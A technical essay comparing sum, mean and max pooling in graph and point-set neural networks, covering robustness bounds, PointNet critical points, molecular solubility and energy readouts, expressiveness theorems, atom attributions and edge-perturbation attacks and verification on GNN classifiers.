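Nikolentzos and Skianis prove that, for any two sets, the means differ by at most the earth mover's distance between the sets, the sums by at most the matching distance, and the maxima by at most the Hausdorff distance. When the elements are vectors with $d$ channels, the bound for max pooling becomes $\sqrt{d}$ times the Hausdorff distance, or 8 times for 64 channels, because every channel's maximum can change by the full Hausdorff distance.

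They also prove that no other combination of aggregator and distance works for sets of varying size. The table already rules out some of them. Copying both elements changes the sum by 4 although the earth mover's and Hausdorff distances are 0, so no constant multiple of either distance can bound the change. Adding a 0 changes the mean although the matching distance is 0. Copying only the 3 raises the mean from 2 to 2.33 although the Hausdorff distance is 0. Max pooling fails for the matching distance only when there are negative numbers. For example, adding 0.1 to {−10} gives a set at a matching distance of 0.1 from the original, but it raises the maximum by 10.1.

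The theorem states that max pooling is not Lipschitz for the earth mover's distance on sets of at most $M$ elements, but this part of the proof uses sets that grow without limit. If no set has more than $M$ elements, every element carries at least $1/M$ of the mass, so a channel's maximum can't change by more than $M$ times the earth mover's distance. The Lipschitz constant is then large but finite. For sets of equal size, the paper shows that max pooling is Lipschitz for all three distances, while the mean and sum are still not Lipschitz for the Hausdorff distance.

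In complete networks, which have trained layers before and after the pooling, the guarantees for mean and max still hold, but with larger constants. A sum network can lose its guarantee because of the bias terms in $h$, which also interfere with zero-padding. An extra element close to zero adds almost nothing to the matching distance, but the bias makes it add a fixed amount to the sum.

### One extreme point, or a little noise everywhere

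When one element is added to a set of $n$, the earth mover's distance between the original and enlarged sets is at most the new element's average distance from the others, divided by $n + 1$. The Hausdorff distance between them is the new element's distance from its nearest existing element. If a new point is 10 units from each of 1,000 others, the mean can change by at most 0.01, while a channel's maximum can change by up to 10. With more existing points at the same distance, the limit for the mean would be smaller, but the limit for the maximum would still be 10.

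Nikolentzos and Skianis tested this on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 3D models of objects in 40 categories. After training, they added one point to every test object, choosing the point with the largest distance from the origin in any of the samples. In a separate test on Polarity, a set of 10,662 snippets from film reviews, they added random noise to every word vector. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost:

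| Pooling | One extreme point (ModelNet40) | Noise on every word (Polarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Max | 20.1 | 4.8 |

They did not include sum pooling in this test, so it provides no ranking of all three.

The outlier result agrees with the theory. The noise result is harder to interpret, because the noise in each channel was a random number between 0 and 0.2. Its average is 0.1, so it moved all the words in the same direction, and averaging over a review can't remove a shared shift. Noise centred on zero would largely cancel in the mean, especially in long reviews. The 13.6 points therefore don't show that mean pooling is fragile under random noise in general.

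The loss of 20.1 points need not contradict Qi and colleagues' description of their max network as robust to outliers. Their network classified more than 80% of ModelNet40 objects correctly even when 20% of the points were outliers, but it was trained with outliers, which were scattered within the same unit sphere as the object. A network can learn to keep its channels low where stray points often appear, but training does not push it to do so for a kind of point absent from the training data.

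Nikolentzos and Skianis also tested mean and max networks on reviews of different lengths. They sorted 2,000 reviews by length into ten groups, trained on either the shortest or the longest group, and tested on all ten. The loss of accuracy correlated strongly (0.90 to 0.94) with the distance between the training and test groups, measured by the earth mover's distance for the mean network and the Hausdorff distance for the max network. These correlations are weaker support than they look, because both quantities probably increase with the difference in length, and with only ten groups, almost any two steadily increasing quantities would correlate strongly.

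### PointNet's critical points

PointNet classifies an object from points on its surface, usually 1,024 of them, by max pooling each of 1,024 channels across the points. On ModelNet40, a basic version reached 87.1% accuracy with max pooling, 83.8% with mean pooling and 83.0% with an average using learned weights. Qi and colleagues did not report results for a plain sum.

They call the points that supply the maximum in at least one channel the critical points. There are at most $K$ of them, counting one point per channel. They also define an upper-bound shape, which contains every location where adding a point would not raise the maximum in any channel. To draw it, they ran a whole cube of locations through $h$ and kept those that met this condition. Any point cloud that contains all the critical points and stays within the upper-bound shape has exactly the same pooled vector as the original,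 and so gets the same prediction.

These two sets of points show what the network ignores on a particular object. In the published pictures, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton. The upper-bound shape shows where someone could add thousands of points without any effect. More points from the same surface mostly land in or very near it, which helps explain why the number of points causes so little trouble here. Accuracy levelled off at around 1,000 points.

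The theorem's limit of $K$ doesn't guarantee that there are few critical points, since with 1,024 channels and 1,024 points, every point could be critical. The evidence that there are far fewer comes from the pictures. The full PointNet also has two small alignment networks, each with its own max pooling over the points, so the exact guarantee holds for the full network only if the critical points of those poolings are kept too.

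The theorem alone also cannot explain PointNet's robustness to missing points. When Qi and colleagues deleted half of the points at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. If an object has 100 critical points, the chance that all of them survive is $1/2^{100}$, so the pooled vector almost certainly changed. Presumably it changed very little, because when a critical point was lost, a surviving neighbour from outside the critical set had nearly the same values and took its place.

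This limits what the critical points can explain. Suppose that three points send the following values, and that the score is simply the first channel:

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Q | 4.9 | 0 | No |
| R | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Q falls just short of the maximum, like the second sick neighbour in the infection task, and would keep the score at 4.9 if P were removed. R is critical even though it has no effect on the score, because the definition covers only the pooling step, not how later layers use each channel. A winner-take-all attribution would correctly assign zero to R, but also to Q.

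The critical points are therefore sufficient for the prediction but may not be necessary. Removing all the other points would not change the output, but those points may still contain evidence for it. Deleting the critical points and running the network again would show whether the remaining points support the same class.

Robustness to random changes also doesn't imply robustness to deliberate ones. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) disputes the claim that PointNet is robust by showing that carefully chosen changes to the points can alter its predictions. Attacks that target the critical points succeed too, and an attacker can use the list of critical points to decide where to start.

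## Molecular solubility, where the prediction needs a total

Adding atoms to a molecule makes it a different substance, whereas a scanned object can gain points and keep its shape. A molecule's solubility in water depends partly on how many atoms of each kind it has. Hydroxyl groups (OH, an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen) attract water and raise solubility, while carbon chains and rings lower it. Chemists usually give solubility as the base-10 logarithm of moles per litre, so a difference of 1 is a tenfold difference in solubility.

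Baldassarre and Azizpour's second task, after infection, was predicting solubility. They used a dataset of about 1,000 organic molecules from Duvenaud, Maclaurin and colleagues (2015), whose *Convolutional Networks on Graphs for Learning Molecular Fingerprints* introduced an early graph network. Baldassarre and Azizpour's networks had three to five message-passing layers with 64, 128 or 256 channels. With sum or mean pooling, they did about as well as the 2015 network, which had an error of 0.52, or a factor of about 3.3 in the amount dissolved. Max pooling "performed much worse, probably due to the nature of the task", but the paper gives no figure for it. Each network used the same pooling everywhere, so the result doesn't show whether max pooling hurt performance when combining neighbours or in the readout.

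### One hydroxyl group or three

Suppose each hydroxyl oxygen sends (1, 0) to the readout and each carbon sends (0, 1). The last column uses invented weights of +1.2 per hydroxyl group and −0.5 per carbon.

| Molecule | OH groups | Carbons | Sum | Mean | Max | Score from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexan-1-ol | 1 | 6 | (1, 6) | (0.14, 0.86) | (1, 1) | −1.8 |
| Hexane-1,6-diol | 2 | 6 | (2, 6) | (0.25, 0.75) | (1, 1) | −0.6 |
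| Hexane-1,2,6-triol | 3 | 6 | (3, 6) | (0.33, 0.67) | (1, 1) | +0.6 |
| Dodecane-1,12-diol | 2 | 12 | (2, 12) | (0.14, 0.86) | (1, 1) | −3.6 |

A max readout must give all four molecules the same prediction. A mean readout separates the first three but cannot distinguish hexan-1-ol from dodecane-1,12-diol, which has twice as many of both groups.

A trained network also has information about each atom's surroundings, which message passing adds. A max readout can therefore detect that hexan-1-ol ends in a CH₃ group and hexane-1,6-diol doesn't. But the presence or absence of a CH₃ group is a clue to the number of hydroxyl groups only in molecules with structures like these.

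Such clues can still be useful. Before graph networks, chemists often described molecules with circular fingerprints, long lists of zeros and ones that record which fragments are present but not how often, which is the same as max pooling over the fragments. Duvenaud and colleagues replaced these binary entries with sums. When they left their network's weights large and random, its solubility predictions were about as accurate as those from circular fingerprints, so summing fragments did not help much by itself. Training the weights made the predictions more accurate.

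### Properties that grow with the molecule

Schweidtmann, Rittig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Physical pooling functions in graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* that the choice of readout should depend on the physics of the property being predicted. They recommend a sum readout for properties that grow with the number of atoms, such as a molecule's weight or the energy needed to break it into separate atoms. For properties that don't, such as the energy of a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital (HOMO), they recommend comparing all three readouts.

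Their simplest test was to predict the molecular weight of alkanes, which consist of carbon and hydrogen joined by single bonds without rings. They trained networks on alkanes with up to 30 carbons and tested them on others of that size and on larger ones, with 35 to 60 carbons. These are the average errors over ten training runs:

| Readout | Up to 30 carbons | 35 to 60 carbons |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.06 g/mol | 6.5 g/mol |
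| Mean | 0.7 g/mol | 63 g/mol |
| Max | 31 g/mol | 213 g/mol |

Max fails because it ignores how many times a vector occurs. The networks had three message-passing layers, so each carbon's vector depends only on atoms up to three steps away. Once a straight chain has nine carbons, each further carbon only adds another copy of a vector from the middle of the chain. A max readout therefore gives the same prediction for nonane (128 g/mol) and the straight chain of 60 carbons (844 g/mol).

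The mean readout's small error on the smaller alkanes is more surprising, because an average does not usually determine a total. However, an alkane with $n$ carbons has $2n + 2$ hydrogens, or $2 + 2/n$ per carbon, so the network can work out $n$ from this average. If it does, it will be less accurate on larger molecules, because the average falls only from 2.067 at 30 carbons to 2.033 at 60, while the weight rises by 421 g/mol. With a sum readout, the weight is a linear function of the totals, and the error on the larger alkanes was only about 1%.

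The second test used QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules with properties calculated from quantum mechanics. Schweidtmann and colleagues trained on molecules with up to eight heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) and tested on those with nine. They used a basic graph network, the 1-GNN, and the more accurate MXMNet, which also takes distances and angles into account. All errors are in electronvolts:

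| Property | Network | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomisation energy at 0 K | 1-GNN | 1.37 | 8.08 | 8.10 |
| | MXMNet | 0.027 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| HOMO energy | 1-GNN | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| | MXMNet | 0.227 | 0.069 | 0.074 |
| Gap between the HOMO and the next orbital | 1-GNN | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.208 |
| | MXMNet | 0.390 | 0.119 | 0.126 |

The wrong readout led to much larger errors even when molecules had only one extra heavy atom. For the atomisation energy, MXMNet's error was about 50 times as large with a mean readout as with a sum. For the two orbital properties, the error was more than three times as large with a sum as with a mean, but only in MXMNet. This second result is less certain because the sum's errors varied widely across only three training runs.

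Researchers still divide the properties this way. *Electron-Density-Informed Molecular Property Prediction Using Surrogate Functionals* (2026) sums atom contributions to predict energies and heat capacity, and averages the atoms' vectors to predict orbital energies.

Some properties fit neither a sum nor a mean. According to *Coupled-cluster molecular properties across the main group that extrapolate beyond training size* (2026), once a chain is longer than the range of surroundings the model uses for each atom, a sum of local contributions grows in proportion to the chain's length and a mean stays constant. But the polarisability of one family of chains, which measures how easily an electric field shifts their electrons, rises about 12-fold as the chain grows from one unit to eight. That is faster than in proportion to length, and a sum of local contributions can't match such growth indefinitely.

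Solubility isn't a pure total either, since mean pooling did as well as sum in the 2019 experiment. For those thousand molecules, the proportions of the different groups, together with indirect clues about size, seem to have been enough. *Accurate, reliable and interpretable solubility prediction of druglike molecules with attention pooling* (2022) reports that a readout that learns how much weight to give each atom beat the mean with all three types of message-passing layer tested. Learned readouts often do better on other data too. *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Readouts* (Buterez, Janet and colleagues, 2022) reports that, when the network predicts a number, the best learned readout beat the best of sum, mean and max in 36 of 45 combinations of dataset and message-passing layer.

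### What each aggregator can tell apart

Xu and colleagues first stated the general rule behind the four molecules in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* With a suitable message function, two neighbourhoods get the same result under these conditions:

| Aggregator | Same result only if the neighbourhoods have |
|---|---|
| Sum | the same values, each the same number of times |
| Mean | the same values in the same proportions |
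| Max | the same values, however often each occurs |

The message function matters because different neighbourhoods can have the same plain sum, as 5 + 5 and 4 + 6 do. One solution is for a neighbour of type $a$ to send $10^a$. Two neighbours of type 1 and four of type 3 then give 4,020, and the digits show how many of each type there are. With ten neighbours of type 1, however, the sum is 100, the same as for one neighbour of type 2. The proof therefore assumes a limit on the size of the neighbourhood, as well as a countable set of possible features.

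In their experiments, the differences were largest when the nodes had no informative features. On two sets of Reddit discussion graphs where every node had the same features, networks that averaged over neighbours were right 50% of the time with two classes and 20% with five, no better than guessing. Sum networks reached 92.4% and 57.5%. On NCI1, a set of 4,110 chemical compounds, the gap was much smaller, with 82.7% for sum, 80.9% for mean and 77.8% for max. All three networks used a sum readout on NCI1, so even the max network could count at the last step.

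A network that can tell neighbourhoods apart may still be unable to compute the right answer from them. Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023), in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*, give a simple example. A node has $k$ neighbours, all with the value $c$, and the network must return $c$. Mean and max pooling both give $c$ directly. Sum pooling gives $kc$, but a total of 12 could come from two sixes or three fours. If each neighbour also sends a 1, the network receives $k$ as well, but it must then divide $kc$ by $k$. Rosenbluth et al. prove that no single sum network built from ReLUs can approximate the answer for all values of $k$ and $c$.

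If the features are bounded, a sum network can approximate any mean or max network, but it may have to be much larger, because the required size grows with the desired accuracy and exponentially with the number of layers. In experiments, after training with $k$ and $c$ up to 100, sum networks tested at $k = 500$ had errors about as large as the right answer or larger, while the mean network's relative error stayed below 0.0001.

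*How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2026) compares sum, mean and max aggregation when a single network must work on graphs of every size. It assumes that the update function can be any function, including division, and that the input features are zeros and ones. Under these conditions, sum networks are strictly more expressive than mean networks, which are strictly more expressive than max networks. For example, only sum networks can decide whether a node has at least three neighbours. Sum and mean networks can both decide whether at least half of a node's neighbours are sick, but max networks cannot.

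The results differ for what Hauke and Wałęga call simple networks, in which the update is a linear map followed by a ReLU and the final decision is a threshold. Max is still weaker than sum, but nobody knows whether sum networks can do everything that mean networks can. Hauke and Wałęga suspect they cannot. The task they propose as a counterexample is to compute, for each of a node's neighbours, the share of that neighbour's own neighbours who are sick, and then decide whether the average of these shares is above one half. Two layers of mean pooling can do this directly, whereas a sum network would need to divide at every neighbour.

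Their proof that mean is stronger than max also uses functions that jump from 0 to 1, even for simple networks. Schönherr and Lutz (2025) show why these jumps matter in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*. For graphs of a fixed size, they find the same order of sum, mean and max. But mean falls below max on the properties that a standard logic for graphs can define if one network must handle every size, using continuous update functions and a threshold for its final decision. One such property is whether a node has a neighbour whose own neighbours are all sick. A mean layer gives 1 if all of them are sick and 0.999 if one in a thousand is healthy, and no continuous function separates "all" from "nearly all" cleanly at every size.

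### Contributions of single atoms

Class activation mapping, described earlier, relies on the fact that a sum readout followed by a linear layer divides a prediction exactly among the atoms, apart from the bias. With weights $w$ and bias $b$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{a} w \cdot h_a,$$

where $h_a$ is the final vector of atom $a$. With a mean readout, each contribution is divided by the number of atoms.

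Baldassarre and Azizpour wanted explanations in terms of the original features of atoms and bonds, so they used LRP to go back through all the layers. They show the results for two molecules in detail:

| Molecule | Predicted | Measured | What LRP found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.74 | 0.67 | The largest negative contribution comes from the oxygen in the ring |
| 4-Hexylresorcinol | −2.59 | −2.54 | Positive contributions from the OH groups, negative ones from the long carbon chain |

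The second explanation agrees with textbook chemistry. But the network's predictions for both molecules are unusually accurate, so these examples provide little evidence about explanations of its less accurate predictions.

They also tested an explanation by changing a molecule step by step, starting from the parts with positive relevance. They turned single carbon–oxygen bonds into double bonds and then removed oxygen atoms, checking that each result was a possible molecule. The predicted solubility fell, as it should if the explanation was right. This method avoids the impossible molecules that ordinary occlusion can produce, but it requires a chemist's knowledge, and they tried it on only one molecule.

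Here too, the biases absorb some of the relevance. If an output of 2 is the sum of contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of −1, LRP assigns the inputs relevances of 2 and 1, which add up to 3. Biases in earlier layers can matter more, since a sum readout adds their effect once for every atom. An effect of −0.05 per atom adds up to −0.5 in a molecule of ten atoms and −1.5 in one of thirty.

The zero point of log solubility is arbitrary. Measuring in millimoles per litre instead of moles per litre adds 3 to every value without changing the chemistry. A network trained on the new values might put the 3 into its final bias or spread it over the atoms, which could turn negative contributions positive. Comparing the contributions of two atoms is therefore safer than interpreting the sign of one.

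The total in the formula is exact, but each atom's contribution, $w \cdot h_a$, varies with its surroundings, because after three layers $h_a$ depends on everything within three steps of atom $a$. Glucose, for example, has five oxygens in OH groups and one in the ring, and the network computes a different $h_a$ for the one in the ring.

Suppose that in hexan-1-ol the oxygen contributes +0.8, the carbon next to it +0.1, and an ordinary chain carbon −0.4. Replacing the OH group with a hydrogen removes the oxygen's 0.8 and also turns the neighbouring carbon into an ordinary one, which lowers that carbon's contribution by 0.5. The prediction therefore falls by 1.3, which is more than the oxygen's own contribution.

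### Interactions between atoms

Exact Shapley interactions show which effects atoms have only in combination. For two atoms $i$ and $j$, the basic quantity is

$$m(i,j) = f(i,j) - f(i) - f(j) + f(\varnothing),$$

where $f(i,j)$ is the prediction when the network sees the features of only these two atoms and average features for all the others. A positive value means that the atoms do more together than separately, and a negative one means that they are partly redundant. Similar formulas cover larger groups.

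A molecule of 30 atoms has $2^{30}$ subsets, so computing all the interactions directly takes more than a billion runs of the network. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) needed only 7,693 for one such molecule in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*. Their method requires a sum or mean readout followed by a linear layer, which makes the prediction a total of terms that each depend on one atom's surroundings. The interaction among a group of atoms is exactly zero unless they all appear together in at least one term.

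The reduction in runs depends on small neighbourhoods. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the molecule but exponentially with the number of atoms in each atom's receptive field. This suits organic molecules, where a carbon has at most four neighbours. In a contact network, a person with 40 contacts would require $2^{41}$ runs, or about 2.2 trillion, even with a single message-passing layer.

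Interactions can reveal patterns that are not visible in single contributions. For a network trained to recognise benzene rings, the largest positive interaction in one 21-atom molecule was among the ring's six carbons. In a molecule that another network correctly classified as mutagenic, the bonds of the NO₂ groups contributed more through interactions than the nitrogen atoms did by themselves.

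Muschalik and colleagues also trained a network with a nonlinear readout. It performed about as well, but atoms too far apart to exchange messages interacted. A max readout can have the same effect. Suppose two distant OH groups each supply a 1 in the same channel, and all other atoms supply 0. With a sum readout, their interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. With a max readout, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either group alone is enough to make the maximum 1.

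## Real networks, and what happens when edges are added or removed

A molecule's weight is the sum of its atoms' weights, so predicting it requires a total. There is no similar argument for predicting the topic of a scientific article or the category of a product in a shop, so researchers have to compare aggregators by experiment. Neighbourhoods can also be much larger than in a molecule. In one of the Facebook networks below, people have 90 friends on average.

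### One architecture on 24 datasets

Sharma and Sharma (2026) ran such a comparison in *When Design Rules Break*, on 24 datasets that include citation, co-authorship, co-purchase and friendship networks. Each dataset is a single graph, and the task is to classify its nodes. Sharma and Sharma used a two-layer GIN, which adds a node's own vector to the aggregate of its neighbours' vectors, and changed only the aggregator. They trained each version ten times, without the normalisation layers that usually keep values at a similar scale.

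The table shows the accuracies on the eight datasets where a neighbour's class is the best clue to a node's own class.

| Dataset | Type | Mean degree | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Citation | 2.7 | 0.609 | 0.600 | 0.567 |
| Cora | Citation | 3.9 | 0.755 | 0.730 | 0.686 |
| PubMed | Citation | 4.5 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| DBLP | Citation | 5.5 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.824 |
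| Coauthor-CS | Co-authorship | 8.9 | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.406 |
| Coauthor-Physics | Co-authorship | 14.4 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.760 |
| Amazon-Photo | Co-purchase | 31.1 | 0.899 | 0.896 | 0.333 |
| Amazon-Computers | Co-purchase | 35.8 | 0.829 | 0.373 | 0.373 |

For this group, the paper reports average accuracies over seven datasets of 0.796 for sum, 0.783 for max and 0.534 for mean. However, its table lists eight datasets, with averages of 0.825, 0.764 and 0.588. Dropping any one of the eight leaves sum with an average of at least 0.805, so no choice of seven produces the published figures. The individual results are therefore a better guide. Without Amazon-Computers, sum averages 0.824 and max 0.820, so that dataset accounts for nearly all of the difference between them.

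Sum pooling was best on 13 of the 24 datasets, max on eight and mean on one. On the other two, all three versions learned only to predict the most common class.

The five Facebook networks come from American colleges, and the task is to predict each person's gender. Sum averages 0.758 across them, max 0.738 and mean 0.680. When Sharma and Sharma replaced people's features with random noise, sum's lead over mean grew on all three networks they could test, so the lead doesn't depend on the features. The number of friends may help predict gender, and a sum reflects that number more directly than a mean does. Training a classifier on that number alone would test this.

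But sum's lead over mean is uncertain. A separate experiment varied the number of layers, and with two layers, as in the main comparison, mean beat sum on three of four Facebook networks. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### The failure on Amazon-Computers

In Amazon-Computers, nodes are products and edges link products that people often buy together. Sharma and Sharma suggest that max pooling fails there because counts are "structurally necessary" on some graphs of this kind.

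Failed training is a more likely explanation. Max and mean have the same accuracy to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if both had learned something about the products. The largest of the ten categories contains about 37.5% of the products, so both networks probably chose it nearly every time. On Amazon-Photo, a similar graph with almost as many neighbours per product, max came within 0.003 of sum.

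Sharma and Sharma also compared sum and mean with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a common spread. Sum's lead over mean on Amazon-Computers shrank from 0.456 to 0.063. Batch normalisation doesn't give a mean network any neighbour counts, so the lack of counts can't explain most of the original gap. They did not rerun the max network with batch normalisation, which would be the most direct test.

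### Aggregation without training

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, provide stronger evidence. They removed training from the aggregation. For each node, they computed the mean, sum, maximum and minimum of its neighbours' raw features, then aggregated the results again to cover nodes two or more steps away. They combined these numbers with the node's own features in one table row and trained an ordinary neural network on the rows. This matched or beat trained graph networks on 12 of 14 benchmarks.

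They also tried one aggregator at a time. These are the test accuracies in percent on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | No neighbours | Sum | Max | Mean | Best trained graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Computers | 87.8 | 91.8 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Amazon-Photo | 93.6 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 49.0 | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| CiteSeer | 57.2 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 72.7 |
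| Coauthor-CS | 93.8 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 96.0 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 97.5 |

On Amazon-Computers, max pooling beats sum pooling, and a classifier that ignores the neighbours gets 87.8% accuracy, more than twice that of the max version of GIN. Neighbour counts are therefore not necessary there. Mean pooling's collapse on Coauthor-CS and Amazon-Photo also disappears.

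Max pooling loses information as neighbourhoods grow. Suppose 5% of nodes have some yes-or-no feature, independently. The chance that at least one neighbour has it is 23% with five neighbours and 84% with 36, and with several hundred nodes in range it is practically 100%. The maximum is then 1 for almost every node and no longer helps tell nodes apart. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz make the same point about including more distant nodes. On most of these benchmarks, one or two steps were enough, so the loss had little effect.

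The two exceptions were Minesweeper (90.0 against 97.7 for the best graph network) and Roman-Empire (78.1 against 91.1). The best trained networks on these two datasets used around ten layers or more.

In both studies, the training and test nodes belong to the same graph and have a similar range of degrees. The results therefore don't show how a trained network performs on neighbourhoods larger than any it was trained on.

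### What a few changed edges can do

Changing edges after training is a more direct test. Suppose every message lies between 0 and 1. Adding or removing one edge changes a sum by at most 1, so $k$ edits change it by at most $k$. A maximum stays between 0 and 1, so it changes by at most 1 however many edits there are.

In this example, eight neighbours send 0.2 and two send 0.9:

| Change | Sum | Mean | Max |
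|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| Remove one 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Remove one 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Remove both 0.9s | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Add one 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Add five 1.0s | 8.4 | 0.56 | 1.0 |

Removing the neighbour with the largest message doesn't change the maximum if another neighbour sent an equally large one. Lowering the maximum below some value therefore requires removing every neighbour whose message reaches that value, which protects predictions that have redundant evidence. Raising the maximum takes only one new edge. If all ten neighbours had sent 0.2, adding one that sent 1.0 would have raised the maximum by 0.8 and the sum by 1.0. The first added edge can therefore change a maximum nearly as much as a sum, and max pooling only limits the effect of further edges.

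None of this holds when messages are unbounded. If a new neighbour sends a message of 1,000, both the max and the sum change by about 1,000, as they would with one extreme element in a set. Someone who can only add edges between existing nodes is limited to the messages those nodes send.

### Checking every possible edit

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a program that uses this kind of reasoning and can prove a prediction safe. Earlier exact methods covered only sum pooling, while GNNev also covers max and mean. The user specifies which edges may change and how many edits to allow. GNNev writes the network and the allowed edits as constraints, then adds the constraint that another class must score at least as high as the predicted one. If the constraints have no solution, the prediction withstands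 every allowed edit. Otherwise, the solution is an edited graph on which the prediction fails.

To speed up the search, the program first works out a range for every value in the network. With sum pooling, the uncertainty of all the neighbours adds up. If each of thirty neighbours has a value that is uncertain by 0.1, their sum is uncertain by 3, but their maximum by at most 0.1. The results go into the next layer as uncertain messages, so the ranges widen again. These are the average widths when the edit is a single deletion, for Cora and for Yelp, a network of online reviews:

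| Aggregator | Cora, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Yelp, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.58 | 7.46 | 91.94 | 1.80 | 28.76 | 711.55 |
| Max | 0.57 | 5.25 | 50.94 | 0.66 | 5.42 | 111.11 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 4.17 | 41.60 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 12.45 |

The learned weights also stretch the ranges, and they differ between the networks, so pooling does not explain all of the widening.

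Narrower ranges did not always make verification faster. Max networks became slow to verify when Liu and colleagues allowed five or more edits, probably because the underlying solver handles maximums inefficiently. On CiteSeer, with a limit of 300 seconds per node, the program left two max predictions undecided for one added edge, 78 for up to five and 152 for up to ten.

Mean networks were clearly the least robust to deleted edges on Cora, CiteSeer and a fraud-detection dataset of Amazon users, even though they had the narrowest ranges in the table. The effect of a change in the aggregate depends on its size relative to the gap between the top two class scores, and mean networks may have small gaps too.

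Many predictions changed after very few edits. In the Amazon fraud data, adding one edge was enough to make a fraudulent account look legitimate. For a sum network that classified whole molecules from the MUTAG dataset, the program could prove for only 6 of 188 predictions that deleting any single edge would leave the prediction unchanged. Some of the edited graphs are not possible molecules, so the practical risk may be smaller than these results suggest.

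### Attacks on the readout

All the whole-graph networks in that study used a sum readout. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, compared different readouts. They first derived limits on how far a small change to the node features can move the graph's vector. In the simplest case, where every node has equal influence and the weights don't stretch anything, a change of size $\epsilon$ gives the following limits for a graph of $n$ nodes and $d$ channels:

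$$\text{sum: } n\,\epsilon \qquad \text{mean: } \epsilon \qquad \text{max: } \sqrt{\min(n, d)}\;\epsilon$$

With 100 nodes and 64 channels, these limits are 100, 1 and 8 times $\epsilon$. They apply to changes in features, not edges.

In their experiments on edges, an attack could add or remove up to 30% of them. The simplest attack tried several random sets of changes and kept the most damaging one. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after:

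| Dataset | Sum readout | Mean readout | Max readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 74.2 → 68.3 | 70.8 → 65.7 | 73.2 → 42.9 |
| D&D (also proteins) | 75.1 → 61.9 | 70.1 → 64.4 | 74.1 → 19.7 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 70.6 → 26.1 | 67.9 → 20.6 | 68.2 → 9.6 |
| ER_MD (molecules) | 64.0 → 55.1 | 61.1 → 51.6 | 61.4 → 52.4 |
| MSRC_9 (images) | 88.6 → 85.6 | 88.6 → 87.8 | 88.6 → 86.3 |

The max readout lost by far the most on the first three datasets, although Ennadir and colleagues had expected it might do better than the others against untargeted attacks. This is probably because random edges give a few nodes unusually large values, and a few such nodes are enough to change the output of a max readout. When the researchers changed features at random instead, the max readout did about as well as the other two.

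Keeping the worst attempt also affects the results. D&D has only two classes, so an accuracy of 19.7% is far below guessing, and random changes alone would hardly produce it. If a max readout's predictions vary more between attempts, keeping the worst one lowers its measured accuracy more.

### Aggregators that resist outliers

Statisticians measure resistance to outliers by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that someone must control to move the result as far as they like. For sum, mean and max pooling, one neighbour is enough, so the share approaches zero as the neighbourhood grows. The median reaches the best possible value, one half. If a neighbour with a message of 1,000 joins three neighbours with messages of 5, 4 and 1, the mean rises from 3.33 to 252.5, while the median rises from 4 to 4.5.

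In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), Geisler and colleagues proposed a graph network aggregator with a breakdown point of one half. It is a smooth version of the medoid, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to the others. They report that it beat other defences against changed edges by a relative margin of up to 450%.

Such an aggregator would be a poor choice for the infection task. If a person has twenty healthy neighbours and one sick one, the sick neighbour is the outlier, so the medoid is a healthy neighbour's message. Resistance to outliers helps only when a small minority of neighbours shouldn't determine the answer.

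### Which edges to test

Minesweeper is unusual among these benchmarks because anyone who knows the game can check an explanation. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz used SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, on a classifier with mean aggregation. The most important input was the share of neighbouring squares with no mines around them. This makes sense, because a square next to such a neighbour can't contain a mine.

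In real networks, nobody knows the true reason a product belongs to a category or an account is fraudulent, but attributions are still useful for choosing which edges to test by removal. Several edges may carry the same evidence, so it is best to remove the top few together and compare the result with removing the same number at random. In a one-layer max network, edges that carry no winning message need no test, but removing a winning edge can make other messages win.

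If the verifier GNNev certifies that a prediction stays the same when up to two edges are deleted, then no single edge or pair of edges is necessary for that prediction, however large their attributions are.

Attributions for existing edges don't show the effect of adding new ones, such as the edge that hid the fraudulent account. One option is to give a missing edge a weight of 0 and compute the gradient with respect to that weight. This works for sum pooling, where even a tiny weight changes the total. With max pooling, a message multiplied by a tiny weight stays below any positive maximum, so the gradient is zero even if the full message would exceed that maximum.

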